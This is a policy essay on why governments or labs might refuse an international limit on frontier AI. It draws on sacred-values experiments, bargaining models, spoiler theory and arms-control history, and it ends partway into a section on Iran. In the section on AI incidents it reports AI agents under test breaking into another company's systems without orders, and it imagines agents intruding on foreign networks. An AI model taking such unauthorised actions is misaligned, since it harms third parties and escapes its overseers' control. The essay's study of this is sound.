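A limit on frontier AI seems very divisible. Negotiators could set a compute ceiling at almost any level, phase it in, exempt medical research, or compensate a country that gave up more than the others. If a party still insists that it cannot accept any limit, the reason probably lies in the party rather than the technology.

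Fearon's history of land deals supports the same point. European princes used to buy, sell and partition territory. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and as late as 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Such deals became much harder even though land was as divisible as before, partly because nationalism led people at home to see territory as part of who they were.

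A side payment might make a deal worse for a party that values refusing to sell as part of its identity. Fearon's model leaves out this possibility, since in the model a side payment always makes a deal more attractive.

### Experiments on sacred values

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*. They presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish Israeli settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

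All the participants opposed the compromises. To find out who held the issues sacred, the researchers asked participants whether any benefit to their people, however great, could justify giving way. Among the settlers, 46% said the Jewish people must never give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% held both Jerusalem and the Palestinian refugees' right of return sacred. About 80% of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

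The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of a deal. In one experiment, some settlers considered a treaty under which Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, absorb no refugees and live alongside a Palestinian state. Others considered the same treaty with an American payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. The rest considered the treaty without the payment, but with the Palestinians giving up their claim to a right of return. Since Israel would absorb no refugees in any version, this concession was purely symbolic. Palestinian participants considered similar sets of deals. In one deal, Israel would pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years if the Palestinians gave up sovereignty over East Jerusalem.

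Among people who held the issue sacred, those who saw the deal with an added benefit reported more anger and disgust, and more support for violent opposition, than those who saw it without one. In some of the experiments the benefit was a life free of violence rather than money, so an aversion to cash does not fully explain the reaction. Among participants who strongly opposed the compromise but did not hold the issue sacred, the benefit reduced opposition, as an economist would expect.

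Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. Among the students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half. Among the settlers, the odds of strong support for a violent response fell by about three quarters. Among the refugees, the odds of saying they would feel joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about half. Participants did not think the concessions made the deal more likely to succeed, so the concessions seem to have mattered in themselves.

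The evidence for symbolic concessions is somewhat weaker than the evidence against payment. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction, and even so the drop in the settlers' average support for violence had a p-value of around 0.06. They also never combined a payment with a symbolic concession, so they can't rule out that money offends less after an apology.

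### Iran's nuclear programme

AI is new, so a better comparison than Jerusalem may be Iran's nuclear programme, which became sacred to some Iranians within living memory. In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) asked 75 Iranians about the programme, which the government had linked to the struggle to nationalise Iranian oil half a century earlier. Only eight treated it as sacred, saying that Iran should not stop the programme however great the benefits. About half said that stopping would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. Among the eight, those shown a deal that included $40 billion from the European Union predicted more anger than those shown the deal without the money, but these groups are far too small to settle anything.

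Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) followed this with an online survey of 1,997 Iranians, reported in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*. They asked 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. Again only a small minority gave the sacred answer, 193 people (14%) for energy and 75 (13%) for weapons. Under the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. Some respondents saw this deal with $40 billion for Iran added, and others saw it with a threat of further sanctions if Iran refused.

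Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, the money and the threat both seemed to backfire. Their effects did not differ significantly, so the researchers pooled the two conditions. In the pooled data, the money or threat raised the anger that these respondents expected from the Iranian public (p = 0.013) and lowered their own approval, though the drop in approval is significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.041). The other respondents were indifferent, and even $40 billion did not make the deal more attractive to them, although they were supposedly open to payment.

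The researchers found no backfire over nuclear weapons, and they suggest this is because Iranians associate nuclear energy more closely than weapons with national sovereignty and religion. They may be right, but the evidence for a difference is weak. Only 75 people held nuclear weapons sacred, so an effect would be hard to detect. When the researchers compared the two surveys directly, the difference in the backfire effect fell just short of significance for anger (p = 0.067) and was far from significant for approval (p = 0.55).

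### From survey answers to decisions of state

Members of the same research group have also studied sacred values in disputes over Sharia law in Indonesia and the Babri Mosque in India. These studies extend the work to other conflicts, but they are weaker support than studies by unconnected teams would be. In earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, people modified their sacred commitments fairly easily. Some psychologists therefore claimed that such values are only "pseudosacred" and that people will give them up for a large enough incentive. Ginges and colleagues reply that those experiments used unrealistic scenarios. Participants in their own studies cared about the issues and lived with the consequences, but they too were judging imaginary offers.

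The Iranian sample was also unusual. In the energy survey, 83% of respondents were men, 76% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 44% lived outside Iran. Respondents in Iran were more likely than those abroad to hold the programme sacred (15% against 10%), so the national share may be higher than the survey's figure.

A more serious limit is that surveys of the public don't show what a government will decide. A government can override public anger, and a leader who shares that anger may still sign if the alternative is worse. But a small minority can matter a great deal if its members run the country. Iranians with sacred values were more religious and felt closer to the regime, so 14% of the public may correspond to a much larger share of the people who decide. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod interviewed leaders in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict as well as members of the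 public. Such interviews are closer to the evidence needed, but they still don't show what leaders would decide.

Dehghani and colleagues see some confirmation in Iran's behaviour, because it built more nuclear facilities and enriched more uranium as sanctions tightened. But other governments imposed sanctions largely because of the enrichment, so sanctions and enrichment would probably have risen together anyway. And in 2015, five years after the survey, Iran's government accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

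Israel was in dire financial straits when it initially rejected material aid that Germany offered as reparation, according to Dehghani and colleagues' 2009 paper. The word "initially" suggests that even this kind of refusal need not be permanent.

None of these experiments involved AI. They give some reason to expect that a payment could backfire with someone who holds AI development sacred, but they do not show how many such people there are or whether any of them could block an agreement.

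### A worked example

A simple model can separate several reasons for refusing an agreement. It is an illustration invented for this purpose, and its numbers are chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. An actor complies if

B + S − K ≥ (1 − d)(G − rC) − dF

The left side is the value of complying, and the right side is the value of defecting.

- B is the value of life under the agreement, and S is any side payment.
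- K is the identity cost, meaning how much it hurts the actor to give up something it sees as part of itself.
- d is the chance that somebody stops the defection, and F is the penalty if they do.
- G is the gain if the defection succeeds.
- r is the actor's own estimate of the chance that success leads to catastrophe, and C is how much it would lose in that case.

For a purely transactional actor with B = 2, G = 40, C = 100, F = 20, d = 0.5, r = 0.1 and K = 0, defection is worth 0.5 × (40 − 10) − 0.5 × 20 = 5, and compliance without a payment is worth 2. A payment of 3 makes compliance worth as much as defection. But if the actor thinks there is only an even chance of receiving the payment, the other parties have to promise 6, which is how Fearon's commitment problem enters the model.

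If the actor has an identity cost of 15, the payment needed for it to accept rises to 18. Without any payment, it would accept only if the chance of being stopped were at least 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the transactional actor.

The experiments suggest that K, the identity cost, may also depend on the offer. Suppose that each unit of payment adds 1.5 units to K because the actor feels insulted. A payment of 10 then raises K from 15 to 30, which leaves the actor further from complying. If every payment raises K by more than its own size, no payment works. Threats can fail in the same way, and more easily. With d = 0.5, the actor expects to escape a penalty half the time, so the penalty counts for only half its size. A threat that raises K by more than that half also leaves the actor further from complying. No study has measured these ratios, and the experiments are evidence only for the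 direction of the effect.

Another actor may have no identity cost but see no danger in AI. With r = 0, defection is worth 10 to it and the price of its compliance is 8. Evidence of danger could replace payment. If this actor believed that r was 0.5, it would comply unpaid because it would no longer want to succeed. Even an estimate of 0.16 would be enough for it to comply unpaid.

A successionist, who thinks it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence, may accept that the risk is real and not mind. If the successionist is indifferent to the outcome, C = 0 and the price is again 8, but evidence of risk doesn't change it. If the successionist would welcome what others call a catastrophe, C is negative and evidence of risk raises the price. With C = −40, the price rises from 10 to 18 when r increases from 0.1 to 0.5.

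| Actor | Payment needed | Chance of being stopped needed, if unpaid | Risk estimate needed, if unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 3 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Identity (K = 15) | 18, or none works | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Sees no risk (r = 0) | 8 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Does not mind the outcome (C = 0) | 8 | 0.63 | None works |

The disbeliever and the successionist would need the same inducement to accept an agreement, and would respond in the same way to inspectors and fines. A government that looked only at their behaviour could easily confuse them and waste years presenting evidence to the successionist, when only the disbeliever might be persuaded by it.

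*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) presents a related model in which two powers have agreed to limit AI and rely on devices built into AI chips to verify or enforce the limits. Each power values keeping the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at U, and either losing or catastrophe at 0. Neither gains by cheating first as long as U × (1 − probability of catastrophe) × (the first cheater's chance of winning) is less than 1. If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, the first cheater would need at least a 74% chance of winning when U is 1.5, or 56% when U is 2. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep a cheater's chances below such levels. They add that a country trailing in the race could offer the leader concessions to join the agreement.

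Aarne and Petrie say that cheating is never worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1/U, but their inequality implies a threshold of 1 − 1/U. For U = 1.5, correcting this lowers the threshold from two thirds to one third, which makes agreements look more stable than Aarne and Petrie claim. A bigger limitation here is that their model assumes both powers agree on the probability of catastrophe and give that outcome a value of zero. It therefore leaves out any actor that doesn't believe in the risk or doesn't mind the outcome.

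### Refusing out of fear

A government may believe that superintelligence is dangerous, attach no special meaning to building it, and still refuse to stop because it expects a rival to cheat. Suppose that the transactional actor in the illustrative model sees a 0.2 chance of losing 50 to a cheating rival if it complies, and thinks that defecting would protect it. That expected loss of 10 raises its price from 3 to 13. Assurance that the rival is complying could remove the expected loss, leaving 3 to pay. The other parties could instead offer the whole 13 in cash, but that would not remove the danger, and a state that fears for its survival may doubt that money could compensate for it.

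Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example of how such fear could produce a race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of superintelligence if it built it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build, even though it knows that doing so could end humanity.

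Some argue that an AI race between two states is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In one illustration, both states get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival is doing so too. Verification could therefore work even if it were far from perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on how much mutual restraint is worth. If it were worth 3 rather than 10, each state would need to put the chance at one half or more.

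Katzke and Futerman assume that states understand the danger and put their own survival first. A state that saw no danger might prefer to race even when the other held back, and assurance about the other's behaviour would not stop it.

Providing assurance can also create a security risk. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets as well. Katzke and Futerman think this would be less of a problem for superintelligence, since the largest training projects would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. They acknowledge that this depends on training continuing to need very large data centres. If inspections did expose important secrets, a fearful state might refuse them,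 even though they were meant to reassure it.

### What "ideological" can mean

People call an actor ideological for at least three reasons: it sees building AI as part of its identity, it does not believe in the risk, or it values the outcome differently from everyone else. An actor that fears for its survival can look equally stubborn. Money might win over an actor that doubts the risk, but evidence may cost less and have a more lasting effect. If an actor holds building AI sacred, a symbolic concession is worth trying before a payment. A fearful actor needs assurance about what its rival is doing. In the model, a successionist, which wants AI to succeed humanity, would still accept a high enough payment and still responds to the chance of being stopped. But if building AI is also central to its identity, prevention may be almost the only option left.

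An actor's reasons for refusing are harder to tell apart in a negotiation than in theory. Someone whose identity depends on building AI has a motive to believe that AI is safe, so what looks like simple disbelief in the risks may persist despite evidence that would convince a neutral person. One test is to ask an actor what would change its mind. A sincere disbeliever should be able to name an experiment or accident that would worry it, and a government that fears a rival should be able to describe inspections of that rival that would satisfy it. Neither answer proves much until the evidence or inspections arrive, because an insincere actor could give the same answers.

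A company's investors may want a return, while its founder sees the work as a calling and the government backing it fears a foreign rival. Compensation could then satisfy the investors but insult the founder and leave the government as afraid as before.

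## How a spoiler turns the parties against each other

An actor that refuses every offer may be too weak to overturn an agreement by itself, but it may still succeed by giving one of the parties a reason to distrust the other. Kydd and Walter (2002) used game theory in *Sabotaging the Peace* to explain how extremists do this and why they sometimes fail.

Kydd and Walter give an example from 1979 in a later paper, *The Strategies of Terrorism*. Iran's relatively moderate prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, met the US national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and was photographed shaking his hand. Three days later, Iranian radicals took 52 Americans hostage in Tehran. Kydd and Walter think the radicals acted because relations were improving, though the radicals were also furious that the United States had admitted the deposed Shah. The radicals could not have defeated either government, but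 the United States broke off diplomatic relations with Iran the following year.

### An attack as evidence

Suppose two sides have negotiated a settlement, and each has to make itself more vulnerable to carry it out. One side's leaders are moderates who say they want peace. They may mean it, or they may plan to break the deal once it suits them. They may or may not be strong enough to restrain the extremists on their own side. Then the extremists attack. The other side sees the attack but not how hard the moderates tried to prevent it. It becomes less confident that the moderates are honest, and if its confidence falls far enough, it abandons the settlement.

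Honest moderates would want to stop an extremist attack, so when one happens, the other side can infer that they either could not stop it or were not honest. The stronger it believes they are, the more likely it is to conclude that they let the attack happen. Kydd and Walter therefore find that extremists are most likely to succeed when their target believes the opposing moderates are strong. This is surprising because a strong partner looks safer to make a deal with. Such a partner may suffer fewer attacks, but each one does more damage.

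Some invented numbers illustrate how large the difference can be. Before any attack, one side puts the chance that the other side's moderates are honest at 0.7. If the moderates are acting in bad faith, the chance of an attack is 0.8. If they are honest, the chance that an attack gets through is 0.2 when they are strong and 0.6 when they are weak.

By Bayes' rule, trust after an attack is the chance that the moderates are honest and an attack occurs, divided by the total chance of an attack. For strong moderates this is (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.37. For weak moderates it is (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.64. If the other side stays only while its trust is at least 0.5, an attack ends its agreement with strong moderates but not with weak ones.

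Weak moderates can't rely on this for long. A second attack would reduce trust in them to 0.57 and a third to just under 0.5. Strong moderates would survive one attack only if trust had started at 0.8 or higher, but they gain more from a period without an attack, which raises trust in them from 0.7 to 0.90, compared with 0.82 for weak moderates.

The threshold is 0.5 if a side would lose as much from being cheated as it would gain from an honest partner, and two thirds if it would lose twice as much. A side with trust of 0.7 would still sign at the higher threshold, but a single attack would then end either agreement. An AI agreement could easily be this fragile if successful cheating might give one side a permanent lead.

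The example also leaves out a drawback of weakness. Weakness may protect moderates from suspicion, but if the other side thinks they cannot restrain anyone, it may still refuse the deal because it decides the deal will never make it safer.

### Hamas and the Oslo process

Kydd and Walter apply the model to the Israeli–Palestinian peace process of the 1990s, with Arafat as the moderate and the Islamist movement Hamas as the spoiler. Hamas's attacks coincided with the ratification and implementation of peace accords, and increased before the Israeli elections of 1996 and 2001, when Labor, the more conciliatory of the two main parties, was in power.

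The early attacks did little damage to the talks. Hamas set off four bombs in the weeks after the first Oslo accord in 1993 and attacked again before two agreements in 1994, but negotiations continued. Few Israelis had expected Arafat to prevent violence. In 1994, only 35% thought the PLO could control terrorism even after it took over Gaza and Jericho. Shimon Peres, then Israel's foreign minister, liked to say that Israel expected complete effort from the PLO rather than complete success.

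In January 1996, Arafat won the Palestinian presidency with 88% of the vote, and Israelis came to see him as a leader who could crack down on Hamas if he chose to. Hamas began a wave of bombings the next month. Israeli support for the peace process fell sharply, and in May Labor lost the election to the more hardline Likud party.

This fits the model, but a lot had changed besides Arafat's standing. An Israeli extremist had assassinated the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, and the 1996 bombings were much deadlier than those of 1993. Some observers think Hamas was avenging its chief bomb-maker, whom Israel had killed that January. Event data suggest that Palestinian groups did not generally answer Israeli actions in kind, which counts against revenge as a general explanation, but the data cover only 1991 to 1995, before the bomb-maker was killed.

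Hamas failed again to prevent an agreement in 1998. It carried out ten attacks in the months before the Wye accord, but Likud's Benjamin Netanyahu signed anyway. By then Arafat had done more to stop Hamas, most Israelis wanted the talks to continue, and the accord gave the US Central Intelligence Agency the job of checking Palestinian efforts against terrorism. Each of these probably helped, but with so few episodes, it is easy to find a factor that explains each result after the fact.

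Israel had spoilers too, such as Baruch Goldstein, a Jewish extremist who attacked Muslim worshippers in Hebron in February 1994. A Washington Institute researcher who interviewed about 75 negotiators, diplomats and experts included the attack among his cases. The model implies that Palestinians who thought Israel could restrain its own extremists had reason to suspect its government.

According to a review published by the LSE, Eric Budd's book *Conflicted Are the Peacemakers* puts less of the blame for Oslo's failure on extremists and emphasises the imbalance of power, the unclear texts of the accords, and the moderates' own ambivalence about peace. If he is right, the Israelis who lost faith in Arafat and the Palestinians who lost faith in Israel may have been partly right too. An attack can therefore damage an agreement by drawing attention to something true as well as by misleading the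 parties.

### Other reasons for violence after a deal

Violence often increases after a government makes concessions. The Basque separatist group ETA killed 73 people between 1968 and 1977. Spain granted the Basque Country partial autonomy in 1978, and ETA killed 235 people from 1978 to 1980. Bueno de Mesquita's *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* explains this pattern without assuming that anyone was trying to influence the government's beliefs.

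In his model, the amount of violence a movement commits is an average of what its moderates and extremists each want, weighted by their influence. Suppose the moderates want two attacks a year, the extremists want ten, and they have equal influence. The movement carries out six. If the moderates accept the government's offer and lay down their weapons, the extremists are left in charge and carry out ten, unless they lose too much money and support in the split.

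Governments may still gain from making the offer, because former members can help them find those who are still fighting. Providing this help also protects the former members somewhat, since they can stop if the government breaks its promises. Peace is therefore never complete in the model, because without a remaining threat the government would not need their help and would have no reason to keep its word.

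The two theories differ over timing. Bueno de Mesquita reads Kydd and Walter as predicting a short burst of violence during negotiations, while his own model allows violence to last as long as the extremists are in control. Deaths from ETA's attacks stayed above their earlier level throughout the 1980s, which fits his model better, but Hamas tended to attack before accords and elections, as Kydd and Walter's theory would lead us to expect. Both mechanisms could operate in the same conflict. Under an AI agreement, too, the researchers willing to stop would leave, so any hidden project would consist of the most committed people. Those who left might be the best source of information about where to look for it.

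Pearlman extends her criticism of Stedman to Kydd and Walter, because the audience for an attack may be the spoiler's own public. A faction that wants popularity at home might hold back while the public is hopeful about peace, then attack once people become frustrated. Kydd and Walter recognise this motive in their later paper but treat it as a separate strategy, which they call outbidding.

Studies of more conflicts confirm that weak groups can do serious harm, but give less detail about how. According to American University's *Spoiling for a Fight*, Michael Findley and Joseph Young found that terrorism by fringe groups in civil wars can derail peace processes, and that attacks after a lull frequently lead to renewed war. They did not try to establish the attackers' motives. Reiter, who built a global dataset of spoiling, concluded that such violence threatens peace only under specific conditions.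 Spoiling affected 65 of 301 peace agreements. Weak groups made most of the attempts to end an agreement outright, and outsiders were more likely than insiders to make such attempts.

The target of an attack also seems to matter. In *Spoiling the broth?*, Arı, Abbs and Nelson (2025) combined data on militia activity in Africa with data on negotiations between governments and rebels. Negotiations were less likely where militias attacked government or rebel forces. Talks with an outside mediator were more likely where militias attacked civilians, which Arı and colleagues attribute to international pressure. These are correlations, and they concern whether talks take place rather than whether a signed agreement survives. Still, they suggest that not every attack by a third party drives the two sides apart. Arı and colleagues also start from the fact that a side can benefit from delegating violence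 to militias, so when one side suspects that the other is behind a militia's attack, it is sometimes right.

Höglund (2004), in *Negotiations Amidst Violence*, suggests another reason why violence may not wreck talks. An attack can remind leaders what continued conflict would be like and make them more determined to reach a deal. It can also make them more afraid of a settlement, by increasing mistrust or dividing their own side. She studied six high-profile incidents in Guatemala, South Africa and Sri Lanka, and found that this fear partly explained why negotiations went into crisis afterwards. Confidence-building by the parties and intervention by outsiders could reduce it. A frightening AI accident might similarly bring two governments closer, particularly if both saw it as an accident.

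### When an AI incident looks like state policy

Nobody has tested these theories on AI. In an agreement between the United States and China, the two governments would fill the role of the moderates, and companies, laboratories or military agencies on either side could fill that of the extremists. A company might carry out a forbidden training run. An employee might leak a model or a training method that the agreement was supposed to contain. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, might break into another country's computers. The injured government would have to decide whether the other government had ordered the act, tolerated it or known nothing about it.

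In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without orders to do so. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. During those four days, OpenAI could have sincerely denied involvement and been wrong. Both companies are American and no international agreement was at stake, so the case does not show how a foreign government would have reacted.

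If Kydd and Walter are right, others would be least likely to believe a government's denial if they thought it controlled its companies tightly, whether or not it did. American officials who assume that a leading Chinese laboratory does nothing important without Beijing's approval would probably treat a forbidden training run there as Beijing's decision. Chinese officials might think the same of an American company with large defence contracts. Even if these assumptions were wrong, the accused government could not easily prove that it lacked control.

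Strict verification, such as the continuous inspections in the Scher draft, might make this problem worse. It should make violations rarer, but if one did occur, the other parties would find it harder to believe that the host government had missed it. Foreign inspectors would help somewhat, because they would have missed it too.

Most bombings barely change the balance of power, so they threaten a settlement mainly through what they seem to reveal about the other side. A forbidden training run, by contrast, could produce a system that gives its owner a real advantage, whoever ordered the run. The injured government might therefore leave the agreement even if it believed the other side's denial, unless it could watch the other side delete the system. Even deletion would not remove what the developers had learned. An unauthorised intrusion is usually more like a bombing, because it would harm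 the agreement largely by creating suspicion.

The parties may turn against each other without a spoiler. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2012), in *Cycles of Distrust*, model two groups whose members sometimes mistake a cooperative act for a hostile one. A single mistake can start a long period of conflict, because each group takes the other's reaction as a sign that it is dealing with extremists, and later members cannot tell how the conflict began. The conflict ends when enough time has passed that a mistake seems a likely explanation, and one group risks cooperating again. Two governments that had gone back to racing for more powerful AI might not have enough time for trust to recover this way.

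### What would make a denial believable

Honest and dishonest governments would both deny responsibility for an incident, so a denial alone should hardly change anyone's mind. The US–China incident channel agreed in September 2026 would not solve this problem if it only carried denials faster. It would need to carry something that an honest government is more willing to provide than a dishonest one.

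Extending the earlier illustration shows this. An incident has reduced trust in a government with strong control over its companies from 0.7 to 0.37, and the other side will stay only if trust is at least 0.5. The chances in the table are again invented.

| What the government does | Chance if honest | Chance if in bad faith | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies responsibility | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
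| Gives joint investigators full access | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| Refuses access | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| Warns the other side before it finds out | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Gives no warning | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.21 |

A joint investigation could save this agreement. Investigators could examine a company's computer logs and interview its staff to show the other side how hard a government tried, which it can't otherwise see. But an honest government might refuse access to protect military or commercial secrets, and in the example its refusal would look almost like an admission of guilt. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on what investigators may see, so they don't have to negotiate access during a crisis.

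A warning helps more in the example because a government that ordered the act would rarely report it first. But once a warning system exists, silence becomes suspicious, even if a government is silent only because it hasn't discovered the incident. OpenAI took several days to recognise the actions of its own agents. Such delays are another reason for the domestic reporting rules that Triolo thinks the channel needs. A government could also abuse the channel by reporting minor incidents to build trust while hiding a major programme.

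Kydd and Walter recommend third-party monitoring of a settlement and, better still, third-party enforcement. The CIA could monitor the Wye agreement because Israel and the Palestinians both accepted it in that role, but no outside power could force the United States or China to comply with an agreement on frontier AI. A technical body with staff from both countries and several others might be able to monitor one. Its findings would be most useful if its members had committed in advance to publish them, regardless of whom they embarrassed.

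The parties could also prepare for incidents before they sign. Young advises negotiators in civil wars to expect spoilers and try not to let the violence derail the talks. If each government accepted beforehand that some companies would break the rules despite its best efforts, an incident would look less like the government's decision. In the illustration, this raises the expected chance of an incident under an honest government from 0.2 to 0.6, which leaves trust after an incident at 0.64 instead of 0.37. But if the parties came to expect incidents as often from an honest government as from a dishonest one, they would learn nothing from an incident, and a cheating government could blame its companies every time.

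## Hidden violation, refusal and withdrawal in arms control

Governments that break treaties tend to deny it, sometimes for decades, and other governments have to judge the denial on little evidence. Treaties between states resemble an AI agreement more than civil wars do, because the parties are governments and the subject is often a technology. The useful questions about each of the five cases below are whether the state was inside or outside the agreement, what motive the evidence supports, how the defection came to light, how others responded and what followed. The table leaves out motive, which is the hardest to establish.

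| State and agreement | Position | How the defection came to light | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | Inside | An outbreak in 1979, then defectors from 1989 | Private pressure, visits to laboratories | Admission in 1992, but military sites stayed closed |
| North Korea, nuclear weapons | Inside, then outside | Inspectors' samples, US intelligence, its own announcement | A deal in 1994, later an end to fuel shipments, then sanctions | First nuclear test in 2006 |
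| India, nuclear weapons | Outside | Open refusal, then a test in 1974 | Export controls and sanctions | Exemption for nuclear trade in 2008 |
| Japan, whaling | Inside, then outside | Its own announcement | Criticism | Whaling in its own waters; the ban survived |
| United States, Iran nuclear deal | Inside, then outside | Its own announcement | European efforts to save the deal | Iran exceeded the limits from 2019; wars in 2025 and 2026 |

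### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the three depositaries (governments that keep the treaty's official records), expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation.

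In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists who examined this account found it plausible. The US government suspected a leak from a nearby military laboratory but could not prove it. Two defectors later provided much better evidence. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, admitted that the weapons programme had existed and that the military had caused the outbreak.

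Much more is known about what the programme did than about why Soviet leaders wanted it. Alibek said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States had a secret programme too, and that he changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991. This is evidence of what the staff believed, but the leaders who approved the expansion may have believed something different. They may have feared an American programme or simply seen a chance to get ahead. In either case, the Soviet Union looks more like a cheat than a spoiler, since it benefited from other countries' compliance and did not try to bring the convention down.

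After Pasechnik's defection, the British and American governments raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev in private, apparently in part to protect his reforms and other arms talks. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The Soviet case supports this only partly, since the United States had publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980. The private pressure led to visits to Biopreparat laboratories in 1991. A further agreement on visits, signed in 1992, broke down within a few years over access to military sites, and Russian officials later returned to denying that the offensive programme had existed.

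### North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. The treaty commits all members except five recognised nuclear-weapon states not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1992, samples taken by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to see two more sites. North Korea responded in March 1993 by announcing that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

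Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production while inspectors watched. In return, the United States promised to arrange the construction of two power reactors, supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished, and move towards normal relations. The freeze lasted eight years, but fuel often arrived late and the reactors fell years behind schedule. Republicans had won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing, and many of them disliked the deal.

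In 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The fuel shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It claimed it owed only one day's notice because the rest of the notice period had already run in 1993. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea has built an arsenal anyway.

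North Korea said it was leaving because the United States threatened it, and President George W. Bush had named it as part of an "axis of evil" in 2002. But the enrichment effort probably began in the 1990s, before Bush took office, so his policy cannot fully explain the effort. North Korea may never have intended to give up nuclear weapons, or it may have kept a second way to build them because it doubted the United States would deliver the reactors. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant, which confirmed that it could enrich uranium but did not show what its leaders had intended in 1994.

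### India

India never signed the NPT. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a device before 1967. China had tested one in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, but India had not tested one by the cutoff. Indian governments called the treaty discriminatory, and Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser who later became foreign minister, described the arrangement as "nuclear apartheid".

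In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by tightening their export controls. India also refused to sign the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests and tested weapons in May 1998.

Principle and security are both documented motives, but how much each mattered can only be inferred. India's proposals for worldwide nuclear disarmament suggest that its complaint about unfairness was sincere, though such proposals are easy to make when nobody expects the great powers to accept them. In 1998 Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee explained the tests to President Clinton mainly by pointing to the threat from China and Pakistan.

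India eventually benefited from refusing to join the NPT. The United States lifted most of its sanctions within a few years, and in 2008 the supplier countries allowed India to buy reactors and fuel without joining. India had stayed out of the treaty without trying to destroy it, so it is better described as a holdout than a spoiler. If an AI agreement would keep some countries behind, India's success might encourage them to wait for better terms.

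### Japan and whaling

Outside arms control, Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission is an unusually clear case of a government defending its exit in cultural terms. The commission began as an organisation of whaling nations and voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Japan objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds. Japan kept killing whales under a treaty exception for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify for the exception.

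In September 2018, the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. In December, Japan announced that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect in mid-2019. The government argued that whaling had sustained local communities and a culture of using whales, and that the commission had abandoned its original aim of managing whales as a resource.

The cultural argument is therefore documented, but it may not have been the main cause. Japanese people ate very little whale by then and the industry relied on subsidies, so commercial gain explains little. Local politics may explain more, since Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's constituency included the whaling port of Shimonoseki and a powerful colleague represented the whaling town of Taiji. These facts suggest a political motive but do not prove it.

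Japan also made a concession as it left by ending its Antarctic hunt, which had caused most of the conflict, and whaling only in its own waters. In its first years outside the commission, it took fewer whales than it had under its research programmes as a member. A commitment that a government describes as cultural may therefore still leave room to bargain over location and scale.

### Iran and the American withdrawal

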